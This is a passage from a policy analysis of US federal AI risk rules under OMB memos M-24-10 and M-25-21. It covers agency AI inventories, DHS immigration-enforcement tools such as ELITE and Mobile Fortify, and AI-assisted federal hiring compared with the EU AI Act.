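Neither memo defines "principal basis." M-25-21 says a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, so adding a reviewer doesn't automatically remove a system from the tier. But OMB adds in a footnote that AI can be part of a decision process in a listed field without being high-impact, if its output is not a principal basis for the decision.

OMB now presumes that a listed use is high-impact when the AI serves as a principal basis for a decision. Read literally, this presumption does very little, because an agency that thinks its tool is not a principal basis could conclude that the presumption never applied and that it has nothing to document. In practice, many agencies have presumed that everything in a listed field is high-impact, then cited the principal-basis test as their reason for taking a use out of that category.

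### What left the list

M-25-21 has a single list of 15 categories. Several of the old entries are gone, but most remain in shorter form, including law enforcement, medical care, immigration, access to benefits and the control of dangerous machinery.

| Use | Presumed list in M-24-10 | Presumed list in M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting elections and voting systems | Listed | Not listed |
| Controlling industrial emissions and waste | Listed | Not listed |
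| Detecting emotions or deception | Listed | Not listed |
| Copying someone's voice or likeness without consent | Listed | Not listed |
| Detecting cheating, monitoring students, influencing admissions | Listed | Not listed |
| Child protection, adoption and custody | Listed | Not listed |
| Credit scoring, and choosing whom to audit | Listed | Only requests for federal loans and benefits |
| Employment | Included workplace surveillance | Federal jobs only; surveillance gone, reassigning staff added |
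| Live translation that informs a decision | Only if no competent interpreter is present | Listed whether or not an interpreter is present |

Some of the deletions probably matter little, because federal agencies rarely run school admissions or decide who gets custody of a child. Others concern work that agencies do. The tax authority chooses whom to audit, and immigration officers and investigators have obvious uses for software that claims to detect lies. The translation entry became wider. Hiring for federal jobs stayed on the list, and the government's personnel office issued its own memo on federal hiring in 2026.

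A use dropped from the list can still be high-impact if it meets the definition, and OMB says the list is not exhaustive. But under M-25-21 an official can simply not flag a lie detector, whereas M-24-10 required a written justification for leaving it out of the rights-impacting category. Outsiders therefore have no document to challenge.

### Determinations and waivers

An agency can avoid safeguards for a use on the presumed list in two ways. It can determine that the use does not meet the definition of high-impact, which removes all the safeguards. Or it can issue a waiver, which removes one or more named safeguards but leaves the use in the high-impact tier.

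Suppose an agency uses AI to flag possible fraud in loan applications. If the agency concludes that a flag is only a minor part of what its investigators consider, it makes a determination. If the agency accepts that the flags decide who gets investigated but thinks consulting the public would teach fraudsters to evade the system, it needs a waiver.

Under M-24-10, only the chief AI officer could make a determination. The officer had to base it on a documented risk assessment of that system in that setting and send OMB the justification and evidence within 30 days. Under M-25-21, "an appropriate agency official" makes the determination and notifies the chief AI officer in writing. The memo does not require a risk assessment for the determination. The chief AI officer can overrule the determination at any time and must give it to OMB on request.

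The rules for waivers hardly changed. The chief AI officer must still personally decide on waivers, based on a written risk assessment, and report them to OMB within 30 days. It is therefore now easier to remove a use from the high-impact tier than to waive a single safeguard. An agency with a borderline system and a tight deadline has a reason to determine that the system is not high-impact.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* calls the new approach a "more flexible, agency-driven model". Agencies must still publish a summary of each determination and each waiver, but OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* sets a deadline for the waiver summaries and none for the determination summaries.

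### The minimum practices, the deadline and pilots

M-25-21 requires seven safeguards, which it calls minimum risk management practices, for every high-impact use. The agency must:

- test the system before deployment and plan how to reduce its risks
- complete an impact assessment, which someone uninvolved in the development reviews and an accountable official signs
- monitor the system for harmful effects once it is in use
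- train the people who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
- let users and the public comment on the system, where appropriate

Three of the 2024 rights safeguards are no longer separate requirements: offering an opt-out, comparing the system's performance across demographic groups, and telling people that AI led to a decision against them. The impact assessment still addresses discrimination, since it must cover effects on civil rights and any information the data contains about protected groups. Dropping the notice requirement weakens the right to appeal, because people are unlikely to contest AI's part in a decision if they don't know it had one. Other laws still require agencies to give notice of many decisions, but not necessarily to mention the AI.

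Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to put the practices in place. After that date, an agency had to safely discontinue any high-impact use that lacked them, unless it had a waiver. According to *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, a report by the trade news site FedScoop, several agencies edited their public lists of AI uses around the deadline. Some added detail about safeguards, and some removed the high-impact label. Removing a label can be an honest correction or the risk hacking that Gasiola and colleagues describe, and the inventories alone don't show which.

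Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are "of limited scale and duration", the chief AI officer certifies them and the agency tracks them centrally. When possible, people who may interact with the AI must be able to choose whether to take part. The agency should still apply the minimum practices where practicable. M-24-10 exempted testing in controlled conditions but not use in the real world.

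Exempting pilots makes sense, because an agency can't learn how a system performs in practice without trying it. But OMB gives no figure for "limited", and a small share of a national benefits programme can be thousands of people. The trial of 500 benefit claims imagined in the last section could qualify, even though ten people would receive a wrong decision. The exemption could also cover many federal AI uses, since Brookings found that nearly 60% of those with a recorded stage were in a pilot or had not yet been deployed.

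### How the inventories work

Each agency must publish a yearly inventory of its AI uses. The requirement began with an executive order in December 2020, and Congress later made it law. In 2023 GAO, the congressional audit office, reviewed the inventories of 20 agencies and found that only five had given comprehensive information for every use. The other 15 had gaps or errors, and two had listed uses that they later decided were not AI.

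The lists have improved since then but still leave a lot out. The Department of Defense does not have to publish one, and most research is exempt. Brookings notes that the 2025 lists also omit AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team President Trump set up that year.

Agencies may also report common commercial uses collectively. OMB's list of these includes drafting documents, summarising long reports and transcribing a virtual meeting or interview. An agency must still report any high-impact use individually, but someone must first notice that the use is high-impact. An interview might be with a job applicant or an asylum seeker, and someone who sees only the label "transcribing" would have no reason to check.

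### What the inventories show

OMB published its combined inventory for 2024 in two versions, which explains why sources disagree about how fast federal AI use has grown.

| Combined inventory | Uses | In the upper tier | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, as of 17 December 2024 | 1,757 | 227 | 12.9% |
| 2024, as of 23 January 2025 | 2,133 | 351 | 16.5% |
| 2025, as of April 2026 | 3,611 | 445 | 12.3% |

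Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* puts growth in reported use cases at 105%, measured from the December 2024 count of 1,757. FedScoop and Brookings put it at about 70%, measured from the January 2025 count of 2,133. The smaller figure is better because the December version, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024), covered 37 agencies and omitted the Departments of Justice, Education and Transportation and the National Credit Union Administration. The January version included all four.

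The same gap distorts the share of uses in the upper tier. With all the agencies included, that share fell from 16.5% in 2024 to 12.3% in 2025, while the number of upper-tier uses rose by about a quarter. Martorana (2025), in *AI in Action*, put the 2024 share at about 13%, which makes it look almost unchanged. She was federal chief information officer at the time and had only the first version, which lacked the Justice Department's late list. That list had 124 rights- or safety-impacting uses out of 240, and it accounts for the whole rise in the 2024 upper-tier count from 227 to 351.

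Part of that fall comes from NASA, which reported 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025. NASA told FedScoop that the increase came from changes in reporting, mainly the inclusion of research projects, not new AI. With NASA excluded from both years, the total grew by about 51% and the upper-tier share fell from 16.6% to about 14%.

The determinations explain some of the rest. Agencies determined that 110 uses presumed to be high-impact were not, including some at the Department of Homeland Security. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) notes that the total of 445 high-impact uses excludes these 110. Including them would raise the high-impact share to about 15%.

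Brookings also compared more than 1,000 uses that it could match by name across the two years. Of the uses in the upper tier in 2024, 175 stayed there in 2025 and 32 did not. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, and the 32 included software that prioritizes threats for FBI field offices. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency explained the change by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight uses moved into the upper tier, including tools for healthcare billing and diagnosis.

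About 85% of the matched uses stayed in the upper tier under the new memo. Agencies could already use the principal-basis argument under M-24-10, but in 2025 they gained an easier procedure for making it.

Agencies differ far more from each other than the two memos do. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 of the 445 high-impact uses, including a tool that summarises clinical data and a voice bot for its call centres. In the January version of OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024), Veterans Affairs put 145 of its 229 uses in the upper tier, while the Department of Health and Human Services put 4 of its 271 there. Some of that gap must reflect different work, because Veterans Affairs treats patients while Health and Human Services mostly funds, researches and regulates. But Health and Human Services also runs the main public health insurance programmes, so a share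 of 1.5% looks too low.

Even for uses that agencies rated high-impact, the public often can't tell whether the safeguards exist. OMB requires agencies to fill in nine fields about risk management for each deployed high-impact use, such as whether they have tested it and whether people can appeal. Brookings found that more than 85% of these uses lacked some of the required information. This doesn't show that the safeguards themselves were missing, since a use with one blank field counts towards the 85%, and agencies first published these lists before the April deadline.

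The figures for 2024 look much better. Martorana reported that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of the uses in the upper tier and independent evaluations for more than 70%. But each rate covers only one safeguard, and both exclude the Justice Department. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that Veterans Affairs had published more about its protections for veterans in 2024 than in 2025. She said the department may still be taking the same care, but that she was much less confident of it without the details.

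### The case for and against the principal-basis test

The main argument for the principal-basis test is that it exempts trivial uses. An AI search tool that helps an official find the right regulation plays some part in every decision that official makes. The 2023 draft covered any output that was "a basis" for a decision, so a cautious agency might have felt obliged to write an impact assessment for the search tool.

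The test also suits a government with thousands of different tasks. OMB can't list every dangerous use, but it can tell officials to look at how much a decision depends on the AI.

Agencies can call almost any tool supporting. Valerie Wirtschafter, who carried out the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that the definition was "extremely narrow". Friedler said that the wording could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. High-impact AI usually informs a person who makes the final decision, and she thinks it is hard to tell from outside whether the AI was a principal basis for the decision. She would rather ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That is much easier to answer, but it would bring the search tool back in.

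The test works worst for software that sorts cases for human attention. Suppose a federal hotline receives 40,000 tips a year. An AI system marks 30,000 of them as low priority, and nobody reads those. Investigators read the other 10,000 and decide for themselves which to pursue, so the agency can fairly say that the AI is not a principal basis for any investigation. But if 0.5% of the unread tips were serious, the agency has missed 150 serious tips solely because of the AI. M-25-21 recognises this kind of harm. Its section on how risks arise mentions an AI application that "silently declines to take an action". The memo lets the agency decide whether to count each low rating as an action and put the system in the upper tier.

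An agency could test its claim that an AI tool only supports decisions. For a few weeks, officials could decide a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's output, and the agency could compare their decisions with those of colleagues who did see it. If the decisions differ a lot, the AI is shaping the results. For the hotline, investigators could read a few hundred of the tips marked low priority. Neither memo requires a test like this before an agency declares that a use is not high-impact.

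## Homeland Security: uses presumed high-impact, then reclassified

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs US border controls, immigration enforcement and airport screening, so an error in its software can lead to someone being detained. It accounts for roughly two in five of the 110 federal AI uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then determined were not.

### The January 2026 inventory

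DHS published its inventory on 28 January 2026. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) gives the ratings for active uses, and Hendrix's *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (2026) gives them for every entry.

| Rating | Active uses | All entries |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact | 51 | 55 |
| Presumed high-impact but determined not | 46 | 49 |
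| Not high-impact | 108 | 134 |
| Total | 205 | 238 |

DHS removed nearly half of the active uses in the first two rows (46 of 97) from the high-impact tier. Across the federal government, the equivalent share was about a fifth. For most of the 46, the department's reason was that the AI only supports a decision and is not its principal basis.

DHS was reading that test narrowly before the current rules. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*, written in early 2025, says that DHS at first presumed every AI use related to immigration was rights-impacting, then withdrew many of those ratings once it applied the principal-basis test. DHS left out of the tier one system that distinguishes people from animals and vehicles along the border, because an agent reviews its output. Just Security objected that the system is meant to set off a chain of events that ends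 in people's detention. In that earlier inventory, DHS put 39 of its 158 active uses, about 25%, in an upper tier. The share was also about 25% in January 2026, under a different president and a different memo.

DHS goes beyond OMB's minimum in one respect. OMB lets any appropriate official make a determination, but DHS says its chief AI officer reviewed each use.

### ELITE and its justification

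The most disputed of the 46 is ELITE, short for Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting for Enforcement. Palantir, a US data analysis company, supplies it to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the DHS agency that arrests and deports people. ICE has used it since June 2025. According to DHS's inventory entry for the tool, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, a language model reads criminal records and warrants and extracts addresses. Officers then decide which leads to pursue and share them between offices to coordinate operations.

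DHS makes three arguments for its rating in the entry. The AI's output is only "normalized address data", meaning addresses in a standard format. Officers review and validate that output before they decide what to do. They also base enforcement decisions on a full investigation, which includes checking the source of the AI's output.

There is a reasonable case for this, because copying an address from a warrant is clerical work and officers who did it by hand made mistakes too.

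But the justification omits some of what the rest of the entry describes. Under "outputs", DHS lists "enriched leads that include AI-extracted addresses", and a lead is a suggestion about whom to look for and where. *ELITE*, an investigation by the technology news site 404 Media, describes a tool that puts potential deportation targets on a map, opens a dossier on each person and gives a "confidence score" for their current address. ICE uses the tool to find places where many people it might detain could be living. The score draws on data from the health department and other agencies, according to 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*.

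DHS could answer that the map and the dossiers are ordinary software, and that the language model only extracts addresses. The inventory entry doesn't mention a score, so it is unclear whether AI produces it. The rating therefore depends on whether the "AI system" is the language model or the whole tool. Under the European Commission's rule on linked parts, the whole tool would probably count as one system. OMB's principal-basis test concerns only the AI's output, which makes it easier to rate the extraction step on its own.

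### What happens if an address is wrong

A wrong address can send officers to the wrong person's home. They may notice the mistake at the door and leave, or they may question whoever lives there. How often this happens depends on the kind of error and on what the officers check.

If the model picks out the address of a victim or a lawyer named in the file, an officer who opens the original document will probably catch the mistake, so the department's promise to validate the source is a good safeguard. But if the model correctly copies an address that the person left four years ago, checking the warrant won't help, because it has the same old address. The officer would need recent evidence of who lives there.

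ICE officers testified about ELITE's leads in a federal case in Oregon in December 2025. The judge later highlighted testimony that the leads were, "generally speaking," "not accurate", as Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* reports. One officer described the app as a map of people with an "immigration nexus", which could be any earlier dealing with the immigration authorities. The map could therefore include people who immigrated lawfully and later became citizens, so even a correct address may lead officers to someone with a legal right to live in the country.

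This testimony was about the leads as a whole, so it doesn't show how often the language model misreads an address. DHS gives no error rate in the entry.

Reviewing leads also doesn't protect a target's neighbours. If officers choose an apartment building because the map shows many possible targets there, they may stop other residents who were never in a lead and about whom nobody has validated anything.

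DHS could measure how much its officers' review catches by taking a random sample of leads and recording how often an officer corrected or rejected the address before an operation, and how often the person sought turned out to live there. If officers almost never reject an address and many addresses turn out to be wrong, the review is not working.

Officers also need time to check. An ICE agent testified in the Oregon case that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day.

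### The tip line

ICE also uses Palantir software to sort tips from the public. According to DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, a language model writes a short summary of each tip submitted online and recommends a case category from a fixed list. ICE has used the system since May 2025. One stated benefit is that staff can find and act on tips in urgent categories more quickly.

DHS files this tool under law enforcement, as it does ELITE, but rates it simply "not high-impact". Unlike ELITE's critics, this tool's critics have no argument to dispute, because the entry gives no reasons for the rating. DHS may have concluded that a tip line falls outside OMB's presumed list, but an outsider can't tell.

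The tool affects both people who need help and people accused in tips. If the model puts a report about a trafficking victim in a routine category, staff may reach it late. If it summarises a spiteful neighbour's vague accusation in one confident line, an analyst may take the accusation more seriously than the original wording deserves. Nobody appears to have documented either case. Nothing in the entry suggests that staff ignore tips in less urgent categories, which is what made the imagined hotline in the last section so harmful.

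Analysts can read the original tip, which should catch many bad summaries. This check is weaker for tips that aren't in English, because the model writes every summary in English and an analyst who can't read the original has to rely on a translation to check the summary.

### Mobile Fortify: rated high, with the safeguards unfinished

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that ICE and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) use to identify people. An officer photographs a face, fingerprints or an identity document, and the app returns possible matches from government records. DHS rates it high-impact.

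ICE began using the Mobile Fortify app on 20 May 2025. Eight months later, DHS's inventory entry for the app still listed all eight safeguards as "in-progress", including pre-deployment testing, the impact assessment, a fail-safe and a way to appeal. The list of potential harms was to come from the impact assessment, which was unfinished.

This did not break OMB's rules at the time, because agencies had a year to put the safeguards in place and ICE launched the app about seven weeks into that year. The high rating was right, but it required almost nothing during the app's first ten months.

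Responsibility for the app is also split. CBP owns and runs the matching models, and ICE says in its entry that it did not train, test or evaluate them.

Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that the app draws on databases with more than 1.2 billion face images. If face-matching software wrongly matched two strangers once in every million comparisons, a search of all 1.2 billion images would produce about 1,200 false matches. Real searches may cover only part of the collection, and the software may show only the closest few matches, but a person with no photo in the database could still be convincingly matched to someone else. 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App* reports from a DHS document that people can't decline a scan and that DHS keeps the photos for 15 years, even if the person is a citizen.

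In the inventory, DHS writes that the app returns "possible matches". But according to 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*, ICE told lawmakers that the result is a "definitive" determination of immigration status, which officers should trust over a birth certificate. In a coalition letter, EPIC (2025), a privacy advocacy group, and its co-signatories wrote that they knew of no other US law enforcement agency whose policy treats a face match as definitive, and that other parts of DHS do not do so either. If officers follow ICE's description, they have little left to check as the human in the loop.

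### The arrests in Woodburn

The best evidence of harm comes from the Oregon case. On 30 October 2025, ICE officers arrested a woman in Woodburn without a warrant and took her to a detention facility in Tacoma, Washington. Court papers call her M-J-M-A-. She challenged her detention in court the same day, and ICE released her within days.

Biometric Update describes the operation based on the judge's opinion. ICE sent the team to an apartment complex because of "intelligence" from its Portland office. Agents read out number plates at random to a colleague, who ran them through a database. When a man got into a white van whose registered owner was on a target list, the team followed the van without confirming who was driving. Later an officer photographed M-J-M-A- and ran the picture through Mobile Fortify. The app returned a "similar person", and the officer wasn't sure it was her. A second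 search returned someone else. 404 Media obtained a CBP official's testimony about what appears to be the same incident, and reports that both names were wrong.

The judge, Mustafa Kasubhai, found that ICE had probably been making unlawful arrests in Oregon. In February 2026 he ordered officers there not to arrest anyone for an immigration violation without a warrant unless they first judged that the particular person was likely to escape before they could get one. His ruling was based on officers' failure to make those individual judgements, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*. It did not concern how DHS had rated its AI.

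The opinion documents an arrest that was probably unlawful, two failed face searches on the woman arrested, and the use of ELITE by officers in Oregon. It does not establish that a wrongly extracted address led anyone to that apartment complex, and no other published case appears to establish that either. EPIC's letter cites one more incident, in which ICE reportedly decided from a biometric match that a US citizen could be deported. Nobody outside the government knows how many such errors there have been.

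Government lawyers argued that a January 2026 memo had resolved the problem, because it told agents to assess and document each person's likelihood of escape. The government appealed the injunction in April. The docket for *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley* on Habeas Dockets shows that Kasubhai certified the case as a class action in June and refused in August to pause or dismiss it. On 2 November he ruled that the defendants had "consistently failed to follow" his order.

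That ruling bears indirectly on the ELITE rating. DHS's justification for the rating depends on officers following a careful process before they act. The judge considered a different step in the process, but found that officers kept skipping it even after a court had ordered them to follow it.

### The July 2026 revision

DHS posted a revised inventory in July 2026, more than three months after OMB's deadline for the safeguards. By then, the department had generally filled in the safeguard sections for its high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a non-profit, asked what had happened between April and July with the uses that had lacked this information.

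Other entries changed in less obvious ways.

| Use | Change in July 2026 | Reason published |
|---|---|---|
| Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity (CBP) | Lowered from high-impact; safeguard details deleted | None |
| Consular Consolidated Database, for screening visa applicants | Lowered from high-impact | An advanced search function, not a principal basis |
| License Plate Capture and Analysis (ICE) | Moved from deployed back to pilot; safeguard fields deleted | None |
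| Answer Engine (airport screening) | Raised to high-impact | None, but safeguards described |
| Real-Time Language Translation Services (ICE) | Moved from pre-deployment to deployed, with a start date of June 2025 | None, but risks and safeguards described |
| AskTSA, which sorted airport customers' queries | Entry deleted | None |

The two lowered ratings show how much a published reason helps. DHS's reason for the visa database was that it is only a search tool. Readers might doubt this, since the database uses facial recognition to detect fraud, but they know what to dispute. For the traveller identity tool, DHS deleted information it had already published. Tom Bowman, also of CDT, called the tool's entry perhaps the most troubling. DHS may simply have followed the form, since OMB requires the safeguard fields only for deployed high-impact uses, but the public lost the evidence it needs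 to judge the new rating.

Moving the licence-plate tool back to a pilot may have exempted it from the safeguards. The tool had been in operation since September 2025, and its safeguard fields were all marked "in-progress". The change was accurate if ICE scaled the tool back, but if ICE still uses it as before, the new label has removed the requirements without reducing the risk.

The translation tool probably moved the other way. Just Security reported that at the end of 2024, DHS did not consider an ICE translation tool, apparently the same one, to be rights-impacting. DHS now rates it high-impact, which fits OMB's wider entry for translation. According to the new start date, officers had been using it in immigration interviews for about a year before the public list showed it as deployed.

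DHS also retired four uses, including the "Hurricane Score", which ICE had used since 2019 on people it allows to live in the community while their immigration cases continue. The software scored each person from one to five, and a higher score meant a greater predicted chance that the person would disappear. Officers could use the score to decide how closely to supervise each person. A review under the Biden administration found that nobody was testing the software enough for bias. Further tests showed no demographic bias, and ICE agreed to keep testing. DHS gave no public reason for retiring the score, and Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that it hadn't helped as intended.

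DHS had rated the Hurricane Score high-impact even though officers considered it "along with many other factors", according to the inventory as quoted by Hendrix. It gave much the same reason for removing ELITE from that tier. The difference may be that a score predicting a person's behaviour looks more like a judgement than an address does. But an officer can weigh a score against the rest of the file, whereas an address determines which door the officer knocks on.

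The four also included an ICE résumé-screening tool. DHS did not answer FedScoop's requests for comment on either version of the inventory, so its position has to be inferred from the entries. Bowman credited the department for revising its list during the year and praised the translation entry as a model of good disclosure.

### Outside checks

In a February 2025 report, the department's inspector general found that DHS had initially left 66 uses out of its AI inventory, including ICE's facial recognition system, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). A year later, the inspector general's office told two senators that it had opened an audit of how the department secures biometric and personal data (DHS OIG, 2026). House Democrats introduced a bill in January 2026 to bar the use of mobile biometric apps away from ports of entry, FedScoop reported.

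These tools may spread beyond the department. Cox reported in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (June 2026) that ICE planned to give potentially more than a thousand police agencies a facial recognition app that checks immigration status. OMB's memo binds only federal agencies, so local police would not have to meet its safeguards in their own use of AI.

Some of the department's uses are not on the public list. Biometric Update's *ICE biometrics underpin broader surveillance network, report argues* summarises a report that found more than 60 uses on an internal inventory that DHS had not disclosed. The report also cites documents showing that DHS conditionally approved facial recognition tools despite questions about whether anyone had tested them adequately.

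## Hiring: one task, two classifications

Employers use AI to read résumés, compare them with a job's requirements and rank the applicants. The EU Act classes this software as high-risk whether or not a recruiter checks the ranking. The US government's personnel office considers it typically not high-impact if an official reads each application independently and justifies the decision from its contents. The two classifications rest on different assumptions about how people behave once a computer has suggested an answer.

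### Recruitment in Annex III

Point 4(a) of Annex III covers AI intended for recruiting or selecting people, including targeting job advertisements, analyzing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates. The European Commission interprets this broadly in its draft guidelines. Recruitment begins when an employer starts looking for possible candidates, even if it hasn't advertised a post, and normally ends when the two sides sign a contract. It also includes hiring freelancers, so a platform that ranks self-employed tradespeople for its customers is running a high-risk system.

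Hiring software is high-risk if it "appreciably influences" the process, for instance by drawing up a shortlist, even if it doesn't decide who gets the job. In the Commission's main example, a tool scores applicants against a job description and lists the top five. Recruiters can review the list and override it, but the tool is high-risk because its scores are a primary input to their decision and could rank women or disabled applicants lower. In the Commission's example of background checks, recruiters formally review every file, but in practice they may put aside anyone the software has flagged as "high risk" before opening the file.

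Many of the draft's examples have a close relative on the other side of the line.

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| Scoring and ranking applicants | Organising the information in CVs into a database that recruiters can search |
| Writing a job description and choosing the qualifications itself | Writing a job description from tasks and qualifications that a recruiter has set |
| Choosing which social media users see a job advertisement | Placing the advertisement according to the content of a website |
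| Matching jobseekers to vacancies for an employment agency | Matching vacancies to a jobseeker who runs the software for themselves |
| Producing a risk score from an applicant's finances and online activity | Confirming an applicant's bar membership in the official register |

The database, the job description and the register check fall within point 4(a), but the filter exempts them. Website advertising and the jobseeker's own software fall outside the entry.

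The job description example shows why the task label is not enough to classify risk. Both versions produce the same kind of document, but in the high-risk one the software decides which qualifications applicants need. The Commission points out that this can strongly affect who succeeds, and that software trained on past recruitment may reproduce old discrimination. An employer could therefore use AI to write a biased requirement without using it to review any applications.

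Other pairs are harder to defend. A searchable CV database is exempt, but a tool that searches CVs by the recruiter's own criteria and returns a shortlist is high-risk, even though a good search function does much the same thing. Job-matching software for jobseekers differs from an agency's mainly in who controls it. Jobseekers can ignore a bad suggestion, which is a fair reason to rate their software as lower risk, but software that steered women towards lower-paid vacancies could do as much damage whether jobseekers or an agency used it.

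### The federal hiring memo

Kupor (2026) gives US agencies very different advice in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, a memo he issued on 27 August. Kupor directs the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring. He warns that agencies "may be compromising efficiency and quality" by not using AI, and cites the government's target of cutting the average time to hire to 80 days.

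Pre-employment screening is on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact. Kupor's advice is about how agencies can determine that a listed use is not high-impact. OPM consulted OMB on the advice, but the advice is not binding, and agencies still have to assess their own systems.

The memo depends on what "independent" review means. In OPM's view, an AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision when an official reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. Kupor adds that human oversight alone does not exempt a system, as OMB had already made clear. The official must also supply their own justification.

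An appendix applies this to seven groups of uses. OPM considers all seven typically not high-impact, on conditions.

| Use | What keeps it out of the upper tier | What puts it in |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting position descriptions and job announcements | An official revises and adopts the draft after checking it against federal standards | The official adopts it without substantive, documented review |
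| Drafting job analyses, required qualifications, scoring plans and interview questions | Staff validate the draft against the job's actual duties before using it | Staff do not complete or document the validation |
| Screening résumés, and checking documents for eligibility, including veterans' preference | AI extracts and summarises; an official reviews the entire package and decides from it | Officials in practice ratify the output |
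| Proposing whom to reject as unqualified; giving reasons for a match | The official traces the reasons to evidence in the application | The official's written reasons merely restate the AI's |
| Rating, ranking or scoring candidates | Each score traces to the scoring plan and the applicant's answers, and an official can check how | Nobody can trace the score, or AI is the only scorer and leaves no basis for review |
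| Checking a file before the final job offer | AI points out missing documents; staff verify any flag that could remove a candidate | The output influences a candidate's rating, ranking or eligibility |
| Analysing completed hiring | The results describe groups and past decisions | An agency reuses them to decide about a person, which OPM treats as a separate use |

OPM says outright that screening, proposing rejections and scoring are presumed high-impact. The other four "may" be.

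The scoring row differs most from the EU's position. The European Commission gives an almost identical example, a system that scores applicants' answers and ranks them for interview, and says no exemption applies. OPM would normally exempt such a system if an official can follow how the software reached each score and certifies the result. The official may check the derivation "in summary form", which is a lighter check than reading and rescoring each answer.

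The memo also rates each step separately. An agency could use AI to draft the qualifications, write the scoring plan and score applicants against it, and each step could stay out of the upper tier if officials met the conditions for that step. The Commission treats a tool that invents the qualifications and then evaluates CVs against them as plainly high-risk. Rating the steps separately is a weakness in the American approach, because an applicant's chances depend on the whole sequence. If the scoring plan is bad, an official who faithfully checks scores against it will confirm bad scores.

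### When the review stops being real

Kupor does set a limit by requiring that a system be treated as high-impact if officials "in practice ratify AI outputs", even if the agency's procedures include a review step. He calls the test "functional, not formal". It is stricter than many federal justifications, in which agencies tend to mention only that a person makes the final decision.

Following the advice in good faith takes a lot of time. An agency might receive 1,000 applications for a post, 600 of them from qualified people, and use software that wrongly marks 30 of those 600 (5%) as unqualified. Officials who spend ten minutes on each application need about 167 hours and might catch 27 of the errors. If they spend a minute skimming each AI summary, they need about 17 hours and might catch three. With the same software, skimming would move the system from one tier to the other, and 27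 qualified people would lose their chance instead of three.

The agency has good reason to prefer the 17 hours, because it adopted AI to save time and has an 80-day target to meet. A summary can help a reviewer who reads the entire package by showing them where to find a licence or a date, but most of the time saved comes from reading less.

OPM requires agencies to establish the accuracy of résumé screening through sampling, with particular attention to decisions that would reject an applicant. Under the memo's model form, the agency commits to reconsidering its rating if tests or audits show that the review isn't working. Kupor also reminds agencies that other laws still apply whatever the rating, so they must check that AI applies veterans' preference correctly and keep open existing routes for applicants to contest an adverse eligibility decision. But he gives no sample size or minimum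 rate of disagreement, so an agency can decide for itself when a review has become a formality.

### Experiments on people who hire with AI

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how independent such reviewers are. Researchers at the University of Washington and Indiana University recruited 528 people online to choose candidates for 16 high- and low-status occupations, in 1,526 scenarios altogether. The researchers controlled the quality of the résumés and signalled race through names and group memberships. Some participants worked alone, and others saw recommendations from a simulated AI that either treated all groups equally or favoured one race.

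Without AI recommendations, or with unbiased ones, people chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, people favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. In some conditions this happened even among people who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant.

Having the résumés in front of them did not make the participants independent of the AI. The result also exposes a gap in OPM's test. If two candidates are equally good, an official can write an honest justification from the record for whichever one the AI prefers. If the AI's preferences follow race, every file would pass an audit and the agency would still have hired by race. Only a comparison across many decisions would reveal this, and OPM puts that kind of analysis in its lowest-risk row, which at least makes it easy for agencies to do.

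Online participants have less at stake than a federal official who must sign a decision, so the 90% figure probably overstates what would happen in an agency. But professional recruiters can also defer to AI. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua, then at Harvard, hired 181 of them to assess 44 résumés each, gave a random subset AI recommendations, and varied the AI's quality. Recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse one. They spent less time on each résumé and were more likely to accept the AI's choice automatically. The effect came mainly from more experienced recruiters.

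This is a problem for anyone who relies on review as a safeguard, because an agency that improves its software may make its reviewers less effective without noticing. OPM's model form would at least require reassessing the rating after a material change to the tool.

Some evidence favours deferring to a machine. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a computerised job test for low-skilled service work. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations made worse hires on average, measured by how long the workers stayed. An official who disagrees with software is therefore not necessarily right, and a high rate of disagreement would not prove that a review was good. But this evidence supports using well-tested software, which is what the high-impact safeguards are for. It does not support exempting software because a person reviews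 it.

Neither experiment on reviewers tested OPM's remedy, a written justification that cites the application. Writing reasons may slow reviewers down enough to think, or they may learn to write reasons for whatever the software suggested. Agencies could find out by planting a few wrong summaries among the real ones and counting how many of them officials catch. Kupor's rule would require an agency whose staff caught almost none to apply the high-impact safeguards.

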